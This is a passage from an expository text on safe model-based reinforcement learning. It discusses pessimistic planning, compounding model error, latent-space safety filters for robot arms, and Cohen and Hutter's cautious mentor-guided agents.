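If the model is calibrated, that solution never overstates the value of an action, because the set includes the true next state and the worst state in the set can't be better than the true one. The main theorem is that if at least one action in a state has a pessimistic value of r_min / (1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. With a large enough C, the true value of any unsafe action is below r_min / (1 − γ). Its pessimistic value is no higher than its true value, so an action that reaches the threshold must be safe.

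Suppose the braking car is travelling at 10 m/s, and its data show only that full braking slows it by between 3 and 6 m/s². In the worst case, it needs 16.7 m to stop. At 20 m from the wall, braking passes the test, so the agent is certain to choose a safe action. At 14 m, every action fails the test. The car could still stop, because full braking actually slows it by 5 m/s², but the theorem guarantees neither a safe choice nor an unsafe one.

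The same thing happens far from the data. To be sure of containing the true next state, the set must be large, and a large set usually contains something terrible. Every action then gets a very low value, and the agent has no guaranteed choice. Thomas and colleagues think it plausible that some action passes the test in the states the agent has already visited. The theorem is useful there, but it offers little help in an unfamiliar place, where foresight matters most. (Guarantees for unknown environments need further assumptions.)

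Calibration is also hard to achieve. Thomas and colleagues suggest building the set from an ensemble, with one predicted state from each network. But a few point predictions will almost never include the exact true state, and all the networks can be wrong in the same direction.

In their experiments, they averaged over the models instead of using the worst case. Averaging worked better, probably because using the worst case made the agent so cautious that it hampered exploration. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

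### How the algorithm works

SMBPO starts by collecting data with random actions. It then repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy and stores the results.
2. The algorithm retrains an ensemble of dynamics models on all the data so far and recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards.
3. Starting from states in the data, it imagines what would happen over the next 10 steps under the current policy. A randomly chosen member of the ensemble makes each prediction.
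4. It updates the value function and the policy on a mixture of 10 percent real and 90 percent imagined steps. Whenever a step ends in the failure set, it values the future at −C / (1 − γ).

A designer's rule identifies failures, so the last step also works for imagined failures. The trained policy acts without lookahead, whereas the ReQueST agent replans at every step. Thomas and colleagues decided against replanning because it can be too slow for real-time control and considers rewards only over a short horizon.

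In tests on four simulated robots, SMBPO had far fewer failures than methods without a dynamics model, but it still had some. The initial random actions can cause failures, and the early models have little data to learn from.

### Errors that build up

Ideally, the imagined horizon should be longer than H*. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps, and 10 worked slightly better. They point out that errors can also compound more over a longer horizon.

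Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, give a standard limit on this error. Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and two nearby states can move apart by at most a factor L in one step. The model's error after k steps is at most L times its error one step earlier, plus a new error of ε. Adding these up gives

error after k steps ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

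With an error of 1 cm per step, the limits are:

| Factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 12 m | 1.4 km |

These are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel. But the table shows why the same model can be reliable for a system that settles by itself and useless for one that magnifies small differences, such as a robot losing its balance.

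Suppose the model of the braking car overestimates the deceleration from braking by 5 percent. At 10 m/s it predicts a stopping distance of 9.5 m instead of 10 m. At 30 m/s it predicts 85.7 m instead of 90 m, so an agent 87 m from the wall would wrongly predict that it could still stop.

According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), compounding error is especially severe in visually complex scenes and where objects make contact, because contact changes motion abruptly. This makes failures such as collisions, falls and dropped objects harder to predict, since they all involve contact.

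Planning makes a learned model's errors more harmful, because an agent that searches the model for high rewards tends to find the places where it is too optimistic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. It is dangerous when the model wrongly predicts that the agent can take a shortcut past the failure set.

The usual precaution is to imagine only a few steps at a time, starting from real states, as SMBPO does. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains this with a theoretical result that the gap between predicted and actual reward grows in proportion to both rollout length and per-step error. Even short rollouts can hurt performance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on nine tasks in which agents trained with one-step models got clearly worse as the imagined horizon grew from 1 to 5 steps. SMBPO may have been able to use 10 steps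 because it keeps collecting data from the states its policy visits, whereas those agents learned from fixed datasets.

Another remedy is to predict a whole sequence at once, so that the model never uses its own output as input. In the same nine-task experiments, a model of this kind had less compounding error. Song and colleagues use a similar approach for both the model and the policy. The policy outputs a sequence of actions, and the model predicts all the resulting states in a single pass. The agent carries out only the first action and then makes a new observation. Predicting the states in a single pass prevents errors from compounding, but the model can still be wrong about the later states.

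### Sending the agent to a halt state

While SMBPO alters the model at states the designer knows are bad, *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) alters it where there is too little data to tell whether a state is bad. MOReL is designed for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out.

MOReL divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the planning model, a known pair leads to the predicted next state, while an unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a penalty at every step. Nobody has to define a set of failure states, because MOReL treats every unknown pair as unsafe.

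In theory, a combination of state and action is known if the predicted probabilities of the next states are guaranteed to be within α of the true ones. Since nobody can check this directly, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and compare their predictions. A combination counts as unknown if any two networks disagree by more than a threshold. This detects a lack of data, but not an error that all four networks share.

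The halt state protects against model exploitation. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy can't score much better in the altered model than in reality. If the model gets the starting states right, the difference is at most

2γ R_max α / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an α of 0.01, this comes to 198 R_max, while the total reward can't exceed 100 R_max. To bring the difference down to 1 percent of the maximum, α would have to be about 0.00005. As a numerical guarantee, the theorem is therefore very weak.

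The experiments are more encouraging. Kidambi and colleagues trained policies for four kinds of simulated walking and running robots on recorded data, and each policy's score in the altered model never substantially exceeded its actual score. Planning in an unaltered model worked well at first, but in three of the four tasks performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model's mistakes.

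MOReL's performance depends heavily on the recorded data. For one two-legged robot, the final score was 3,709 with data from a partly trained policy but 1,290 with the same amount of data from random movements. These scores measure reward, so they are only an indirect measure of how often the robot fell.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sends unknown combinations to a state with no exit, but gives that state a reward of 0 instead of a penalty. This discourages the agent only if it could expect a total reward above 0 by carrying on. If every step had a negative reward, the agent would prefer to enter the state with no exit.

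### Halting too early

An agent that halts at the first sign of uncertainty can miss good routes. *Don't Be Pessimistic Too Early* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a branching path. At one fork, the model can't predict where turning right will lead, but every path after that turn ends at either a treasure or two coins. MOReL sends the agent to HALT at that fork, so the agent goes another way and earns less than two coins.

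The method looks up to K steps past the uncertain point. If every state the agent might have reached after some number of steps is known, the planning model moves the agent to the worst of them and assigns the lowest possible reward to the steps in between. If the agent is still in unknown territory after K steps, the method halts as MOReL does.

In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, the MOReL agent got stuck in a corner with slightly better rewards than its surroundings, because uncertain squares almost enclosed the treasure. The agent with lookahead reached the treasure. On 12 standard sets of robot data, one-step lookahead scored 805 in total, compared with 721 for MOReL with the same learning algorithm and 773 for the original MOReL. Most of the gain came from five datasets, and on two others the score was clearly lower. Wang and colleagues also report the best average score reached at any point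 in training, which a designer couldn't identify without access to the real environment.

The argument is sound for collecting rewards but has a gap when the goal is to avoid failure. The method assigns a low reward to the unknown stretch and then assumes that the agent comes out on the other side, although it could fail partway through. The proof excludes such a failure by assuming that the predicted set contains every state the agent could really reach. This is the calibration assumption again, applied several steps ahead and in the region where the model is least reliable. Halting early is the better default where a failure would be irreversible.

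Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question both pessimism and short horizons. Their agent, NEUBAY, treats each model in an ensemble as a world it might be in. It learns to do well on average across these worlds and to adapt as it finds out which one it is in. It simulates 64 to 512 steps ahead and stops wherever the models disagree too much.

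Ni and colleagues found that, without pessimism, short rollouts fail because they rely heavily on the estimated value of the state where they stop, and that estimate tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 90 percent of its weight after a 10-step rollout, but less than 1 percent after 500 steps. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and had the best reported results on seven. It did best on datasets where the recorded behaviour was poor.

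This is good evidence that long rollouts can work if the agent stops them in the right places, but weaker evidence against pessimism about failures. Ni and colleagues illustrate their argument with two slot machines, where the data cover only one, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the other machine, while their agent tries it a few times and then keeps to the better one. This is sensible because a few bad pulls do little harm. But if trying the unknown option could send the agent off a cliff, it can't learn from the bad result and switch back.

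### Expecting to choose badly later

All the planning rules above, in their theoretical form, assume that the agent will make good decisions later. A cliff edge a few steps away then does no harm to the value of the present state, because the agent expects to turn back in time. An agent can also doubt its own future choices. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, give a formula that values the next state as

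V(s′) = (1 − β) max_a Q(s′, a) + β min_a Q(s′, a),

where β is the weight on the worst choice. With a β of 0, the agent expects to choose perfectly, and with a β of 1 it expects always to make the worst choice available.

Suppose an agent is walking towards a cliff. At every step it can retreat, which ends the walk and is worth 0, or go one step further. Falling off is worth −1, there are no other rewards, and nothing is discounted. With a β of 0.4, the state one step from the edge is worth

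0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4.

One step further back, the worst choice is to walk into that state, so the value is 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16. At k steps from the edge, the value is −0.4^k:

| Steps from the edge | β = 0 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.064 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.010 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.11 |

All of these states are safe because the agent can retreat from them, yet any β above 0 gives them a negative value. Suppose the agent would earn a reward of 0.1 by passing through one of them. With a β of 0.4, it passes through if the state is three steps from the edge but not if it is two. With a β of 0.8, it avoids the state even at ten steps.

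Mahajan and Seymour describe how researchers have used this formula to model anxiety. In the model, a person who doesn't trust themselves to avoid a threat later will fear situations far removed from it. This distrust alone would be enough to produce exaggerated estimates of threat, fear that spreads to harmless situations and persistent avoidance, but the model doesn't show that it causes these symptoms in patients.

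The same values are correct for an agent that actually makes the worst choice 40 percent of the time. If it starts two steps from the edge, its chance of falling is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Doubt about later choices is therefore reasonable for an agent that is still learning or sometimes acts at random, but it becomes a mistake if it remains after the agent improves.

Mahajan and Seymour note that the designer has to decide how pessimistic the agent should be. In practice, SMBPO does not require this decision. Its theory assumes that the agent will make the best possible choices later, but the implemented algorithm averages over the actions the current policy would take, as a safety critic does.

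## Predicting danger from camera images

Thomas and colleagues could write a rule to mark failures because their model predicted quantities such as positions and speeds. A household robot often has little more than cameras. One colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and nobody can write a rule for which combinations of them show sweets spilling out of a bag. But people recognise a spill immediately, so they can label images for a network to learn from.

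### Imagining without pictures

In a world model for images, such as the one in ReQueST's racing game, an encoder compresses each image into a latent state z, often using the previous latent state as well, and a transition model predicts the next latent state from z and an action. An agent can use these predictions to imagine a whole run without generating any images.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used two kinds of world model. For simulated tasks, they trained the encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the image from the latent state. The latent state in one of these models had 544 numbers. For a real robot, they used a pretrained vision network as the encoder and trained only the transition model, which predicts the network's output for the next image.

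Reconstructing and predicting images are general training goals that don't single out the details that matter for safety. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that compression can remove information about hazards and that people can't easily check what a latent state contains.

### The worst moment ahead

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for computing which states are irrecoverable, given a failure set and the dynamics. It also gives the best escape action in each state.

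The method needs a margin l(s), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the braking car, the margin can be the distance to the wall. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min( l(s), max_a V(s′) ),

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The maximum means that the agent picks the best escape. The minimum keeps the lowest margin along the way. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best from s onwards, and a negative value means that it can't avoid failure.

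At 10 m/s the car needs 10 m to stop. If the wall is 14 m away, the lowest margin is 4 m, so V is 4. If the wall is 9 m away, the car has 1 m too little room to stop, so V is −1 even though the current margin is 9 m.

Adding up the margins would hide such a moment. If the margins are 5, 5, −1, 5 and 5 on one route and 2 at each of five steps on another, the first route has the higher total, 19 against 10, even though it passes through a failure. Taking the minimum ranks the second route higher, because its lowest margin is 2 and the first route's is −1. Hans and colleagues used a minimum for their gas turbine for the same reason.

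Engineers traditionally write the margin and the equations of motion by hand and calculate V on a grid of states. A grid over latent states of 544 numbers would have 10^544 cells even with only ten values per number, so a filter that works on latent states has to learn V instead.

### Building the filter

Nakamura and colleagues built such a filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles and must not spill any:

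1. They recorded 1,300 attempts. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 a person made it lift the bag safely, and in 150 a person made it spill sweets. They trained the world model on all of them.
2. They labelled by hand the images that showed a spill.
3. They trained a classifier l(z) to give positive scores to the latent states of safe images and negative scores to those of spills.
4. They learned V and a safety policy, which tries to keep V high, entirely inside the world model. Each imagined run starts from a recorded image, so that it stays close to the data.
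5. When the robot is in use, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow each proposed action. If V is above 0.3 there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. This check runs 15 times a second.

The learned version of V includes a discount factor γ, which makes the updates settle on a single solution:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min( l(z), max_a V(z′) ).

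Discounting shortens the warning, as it does for a safety critic. Suppose l is 1 for every safe state and −1 for every failure, and a spill stays on the table once it happens. If a spill is certain in k steps, V is 1 − 2γ^k. With a γ of 0.99, V is negative only when the spill is at most 68 steps away. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 extends the warning to 104 steps, or about seven seconds at 15 steps a second.

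### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where they could calculate the correct answer. Using only images and the car's heading, the filter classified 97.6 percent of states correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for a filter that had the car's exact position. Most of its errors were false alarms. In a separate test, they removed all right turns from the training data. The filter then erred on the side of caution, rating states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

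The second task needs more than collision avoidance. A robot has to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it may touch and tilt but not topple. In one recorded failure, the classifier recognised the fallen blocks at step 28, while V had already signalled an unavoidable fall at step 14. Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with a safety critic like the one in SQRL, trained in the same world model:

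| Method | Lifted the green block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy with a penalty for toppling | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter prevented almost half of the failures without stopping the robot from working. The critic's threshold was much harder to set, since halving it barely improved safety and almost stopped the robot from lifting the block. Each row covers only 50 attempts.

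On the real arm, the filter overrode a human operator who grabbed the bag by its closed end and pulled up sharply. It only slowed sideways movements, and it allowed a lift from the open end. The researchers also tested the filter on an automatic policy, which they trained on demonstrations with a bag sealed on the inside so that it learned to lift bags by the wrong end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, and in 3 of those it dropped a single sweet. A well-trained policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter.

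The filter also worked with Skittles bags in new colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer, although with one of them it intervened before the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the vision network recognised the bags as similar, but the transition model had never learned how a stiff bag moves. A later version, from Seo and Bajcsy's *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), judges actions by their worst plausible outcome and cut failures on a real robot arm from 44 to 13 percent.

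All these filters depend on examples of failure, such as the 150 deliberate spills. The reachability equation also gives no guarantee here, because the world model, the classifier and V are learned, and any of them can be wrong.

### Naming a new failure with one image

A filter trained on spills does not cover other failures, and adding a new one normally requires learning V again. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure at run time with a picture. For a robot that sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush, the picture might show chocolates in a corner that has to stay clear.

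AnySafe replaces the fixed classifier with a measure of similarity. The encoder turns the user's picture into a latent state z_c, and another network, the projector, reduces both z_c and the current latent state to the features that matter for comparing them. The margin is the negative of the similarity between the two results, so it falls as the scene comes to resemble the picture. During training, the algorithm picks random recorded images and treats each as the failure to avoid. V therefore takes both the current state and the failure as inputs, and a new picture requires no retraining.

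The system also needs a threshold for deciding when two images are similar enough to count as the same failure. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of labelled examples. They collect pairs of images that show the same failure and choose a threshold that recognises at least a given share of such pairs, such as 90 percent. Raising the share to 99 percent makes the robot keep a greater distance. The guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the learned V, which can add further errors.

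In the simulated car task, AnySafe kept the car safe from 92 percent of the starting states where escape was possible, compared with 91 percent for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle and 84 percent for AnySafe without the projector. On the real arm, the researchers replayed 30 sweeping movements that headed for forbidden regions. With AnySafe, the chocolates were too close to the forbidden region less than 2 percent of the time. When the researchers chose a forbidden region between two that fixed filters already covered, AnySafe classified it as unsafe, while none of the fixed filters did.

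One picture is enough only because the projector has already learned from 300 recordings with the chocolates' positions marked. It compares only positions, so it couldn't use a picture of a broken cup to recognize breakage. AnySafe also assumes that the user's picture resembles images in the world model's training data.

The car task also shows a risk of compressing latent states. When Agrawal and colleagues gave V the projector's output instead of the full latent states, the share of safe runs fell from 92 to 50 percent. The projector had kept the car's position but dropped its heading, which a filter needs to determine whether the car can still turn away.

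### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

The latent state sometimes lacks the information needed to predict danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C, but an ordinary camera shows only whether the wax has melted, not its temperature. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when an infrared camera was added, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the ordinary camera alone.

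In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but an ordinary camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has left. The filter trained on these images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot zone, because no burn ever appeared there. The filter with infrared images steered the vehicle straight out.

In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle, so the camera images didn't show whether it was empty or full of rice. The camera-only model could recognise spilled rice, but it had predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake only once in 50 trials.

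Accuracy scores can hide these gaps. On the wax images, a simple classifier using the camera's encoder was right 87 percent of the time, mostly because safe images were common. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each sensor removes. The ordinary camera removed 22 percent and infrared removed 80 percent.

One remedy for the wax task uses infrared images only in training. The world model receives ordinary images but has to predict the infrared images too, so it learns that lifting the pan cools the wax. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but it couldn't time the lift reliably because that camera doesn't measure temperature. On a scale where 0.75 means overheating, the filter with an infrared camera stepped in at 0.70 on average, while this one stepped in at 0.52 and varied almost three times as much.

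For the rice, Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set stricter thresholds, aiming to let through no more than about 12 percent of the movements that cause a spill. The camera-only filter then had to refuse any movement with a predicted risk of 2 percent or more, while the limit for the filter with touch was 24 percent. Both filters let the robot spill rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle, so the lower limit made up for the missing sensor. But it also made the camera-only filter refuse most harmless pours. With an empty bottle, that filter allowed 9 of 50 pours and the filter with touch allowed 30.

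Better sensors don't help if the encoder discards what they record. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) placed a block in a simulated maze, in full view of the camera. They compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair. Adding safety labels to the world model's training let the filter distinguish only 10 percent of the pairs. A filter with a separate encoder, trained on safety labels alone, distinguished 86 percent and refused about half as many safe actions.

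Checking a world model's predictions may not reveal that its latent state omits information needed to detect danger. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a system in which a hidden quantity grows without limit but never affects the latent state. The model predicts every latent state perfectly while the real system becomes increasingly dangerous. Safe and dangerous runs produce identical latent states and actions, so a monitor that relies only on these cannot tell them apart. If the hidden quantity dies down by itself, as sloshing does in a cup, a larger safety margin can be enough. Otherwise, the designer has to change what information the encoder keeps.

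### Training a robot inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to train the policy itself for safety using generated video, rather than correcting an existing policy with a filter. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. It is trained first on collision-free demonstrations and then inside a world model built on the video generator Wan 2.2.

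For each starting image and instruction, the policy proposes 16 different runs. The world model generates video for eight movements at a time. A classifier scores each frame for success, and a small network called the safety head estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. The safety head is a direct danger model that uses the world model's current latent state and the next eight movements.

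The reward is the average success score over the whole run, but the safety cost is the average of only the 16 most dangerous steps. If a run of 240 steps includes an eight-step collision, with a contact probability of 1 during the collision and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.03 over the whole run but 0.5 over the worst 16 steps. The algorithm then makes runs with above-average reward more likely and runs with above-average cost less likely. It raises the weight on safety if the average cost exceeds 0.2 and lowers it otherwise. This method applies constrained reinforcement learning, which Ray and colleagues recommended, to imagined collisions.

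The researchers compared SafeDojo with six other methods that start from the same robot policy. The simulation results below are averages over 16 tasks with an obstacle near the target object. The researchers also tested each method on real robot arms, with ten attempts at each of five tasks.

| Method | How it works | Completed, simulation | Completed without collision, simulation | Any collision, simulation | Completed without collision, real arms |
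|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitates safe demonstrations | 52% | 39% | 36% | 10% |
| AEGIS | Corrects movements using geometry | 32% | 29% | 19% | 16% |
| PPO | Learns from reward alone | 54% | 40% | 39% | 14% |
| SafeVLA | Learns with a limit on safety costs | 54% | 45% | 29% | 36% |
| WMPO | Learns from reward in a world model | 61% | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| WoVR | Learns from reward in a world model | 51% | 38% | 41% | 22% |
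| SafeDojo | Learns with a cost limit in a world model | 65% | 53% | 27% | 70% |

SafeDojo completed the most tasks without a collision. Most of its lead over SafeVLA in simulation came from completing more tasks, since the two had almost the same collision rate. AEGIS had the fewest collisions but completed the fewest tasks. When the obstacles stood further along the robot's path, in positions that no method had trained on, SafeDojo and SafeVLA each completed about 50 percent of tasks safely. SafeDojo's collision rate there was slightly higher, at 26 percent against SafeVLA's 24 percent.

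The real-world result is much stronger. SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the obstacle, while WoVR completed 33, only 11 of them without touching it. Fifty attempts is a small sample, and in simulation SafeDojo had a separate policy for each task while WoVR shared one among four. The training data included 750 simulated collisions for each group of four tasks but none on a real robot. For real robots, not needing recorded accidents is a clear advantage, provided that a good enough simulator exists.

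In a test on one task, adding predicted future states to the safety head's input raised safe completions from 48 to 50 percent but lowered completions overall. Using only predicted states cut safe completions to 36 percent. The researchers suspect that accumulated prediction errors made the scores noisier.

On the same task, the final policy had a predicted cost of 0.10 in imagination, half the permitted amount, but it still hit the obstacle in 28 percent of test runs in the simulator. The predicted cost averages contact over steps, while the collision rate counts whole runs, so a designer who needs a particular collision rate has to measure it outside the world model.

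## Handling situations outside the training data

A deployed agent will eventually encounter a situation its training data don't cover. It can experiment or hold back. Theorists have studied extreme forms of both responses, and engineers have built milder versions.

### Why an agent can't afford to try everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually act as well as possible from their current state in any environment a computer could simulate. This standard sounds undemanding, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as it can from inside the pit.

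Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent has this guarantee, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will either happen or eventually become permanently unreachable. They call the agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because a robot that can't get near a cliff, a road or a power socket can do little else.

As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the proof uses worlds that look the same to the agent until it is too late. Suppose the agent has pressed a button ten times without benefit and never presses it again. In another possible world with the same history, the eleventh press would bring maximum reward forever. The agent doesn't press the button there either, so it is not optimal in that world. To guarantee optimality, it must keep trying every course of action, however often that action has brought no benefit. If one of these has a 0.1 percent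 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

The theorem needs one assumption, that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximum reward forever. Without it, an agent could find such a course of action and stop exploring.

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses Bayesian probability to weigh possible gains against losses. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent tries the second action early on, but after a failure at step 100 it estimates only about a 1 percent chance that the action will ever give a reward. It then stops trying, because another attempt isn't worth the lost reward. This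 is sensible, but how much such an agent explores depends on the beliefs it starts with.

The proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. The mentor has an easier job than the supervisor who trained the Atari Blocker, because the mentor only has to avoid dangerous actions, while the supervisor had to recognise them when the agent attempted them. But when Mentee acts for itself, it chooses actions based on its average expectation, so it may still do something new that merely looks promising.

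### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) closes this gap with a pessimistic agent that judges a policy by the worst environment it might be in, whereas SMBPO's theory judges an action by the worst next state that the model allows.

The agent starts with a large set of world models, here meaning complete hypotheses about how observations and rewards arise, and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. The pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest expected reward in any of the selected models, and the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

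Suppose an agent has three models, with probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent. Pulling an unfamiliar lever would be worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. Carrying on as usual would be worth 0.5 in all three. With a β of 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models and pulls the lever. With a β of 0.99, it keeps all three and does not pull the lever.

This agent has a mentor too. At each step, it samples one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if that result beats its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is 0. Like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

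The safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let E be something that has never happened. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E × w).

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true world. The proof uses a second world that is identical to the true one, except that all reward stops forever once E happens, and c_E is the initial probability of this second world divided by w. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish them, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second world among its models, so any policy that would immediately cause E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then chooses another policy or, if no other policy is worth more than 0, calls the mentor.

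The designers only need a limit on how much computation it would take to check whether E has occurred. Nobody has to describe E or even recognise it when it happens, an advantage that a failure set lacks.

The assumptions are more demanding. The true world must be among the agent's models, along with all the variants in which reward stops after some event. Actual rewards must stay above a fixed positive level, so that the agent doesn't call the mentor forever, and the mentor must not cause the catastrophe. The result also covers only actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to E later is a separate event, which may take more computation to check. Nobody can run the agent with a realistic set of models, because it would have to update the probabilities of too many programs.

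The required pessimism can also be extreme. If w is 1 percent and c_E is one in a thousand, keeping the probability of E below 1 percent requires 1 − β to be at most one ten-millionth. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of watching the mentor first would raise w, though not c_E.

Even if all of this can be arranged, an agent that is too cautious to cause the first blackout of its kind will also be too cautious to cause the first cure of a disease, because the theorem does not distinguish between good and bad events. The paper's first author, michaelcohen (2020), concedes in a forum post with the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that the agent may not be very useful when it is pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it is safe. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares the idea with penalties on an agent's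 overall impact. He doubts that any method that ignores what people value can be safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and still useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among things that have already happened. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever its level of pessimism. This kind of improvement would be enough for driving or running a power grid, but research aims to do something new, so there the objection seems decisive to me.

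### Practising in varied environments

Practical methods replace the vast set of possible worlds with an ensemble. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an experienced driver in a rental car. The driver doesn't know how this car brakes or turns, but knows how much cars vary, and so drives slowly at first.

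CARL first trains an agent in simulators or other places where accidents don't matter. The agent practises many versions of a task, such as driving cars of different widths, without being told which version it is in. An ensemble of dynamics models trained on all this experience therefore predicts a spread of outcomes for each plan. The agent then moves to a new environment where accidents do matter and uses one of two cautious rules to plan.

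The first rule scores a plan by the worst half of its predicted outcomes. Suppose a fast turn has four predicted rewards of 10, 10, 10 and 2, and a slow turn has four of 7. The fast turn has the better average, 8 against 7, but its worst half averages 6, so the agent turns slowly. The second rule needs examples of catastrophic states from the practice phase. It scores a plan by its average reward, minus a penalty for each predicted step in proportion to the share of models that predict a catastrophe there. As the agent gathers data in the new environment and retrains the models, their predictions converge and the agent becomes less cautious.

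Zhang and colleagues tested both rules on four simulated tasks. In the driving task, the agent practised with cars between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide, then had to steer one 0.2 units wide round a corner without touching the edge of the road. Only the agent with the catastrophe penalty managed the turn. In a direct comparison using a slightly narrower car, it drove slowly and swung wide, while an agent with the same models but no penalty clipped the corner.

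The rule based on low reward was much less reliable than the catastrophe penalty. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, an agent using the low-reward rule dropped them more often than an agent with no caution. A running robot with a disabled joint earned about 750 points under this rule, compared with nearly 1,200 without caution and about 1,400 with the catastrophe penalty. Labelling catastrophes separately was clearly worthwhile. When the pole was at least about twice as long as any used in training, the pole-balancing agent failed on nearly every attempt under either rule, although caution delayed the failure.

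CARL also depends on the designer to vary the right things. If the practice cars differ in width but all drive on dry roads, nothing in the training data would lead the ensemble to predict a spread of stopping distances.

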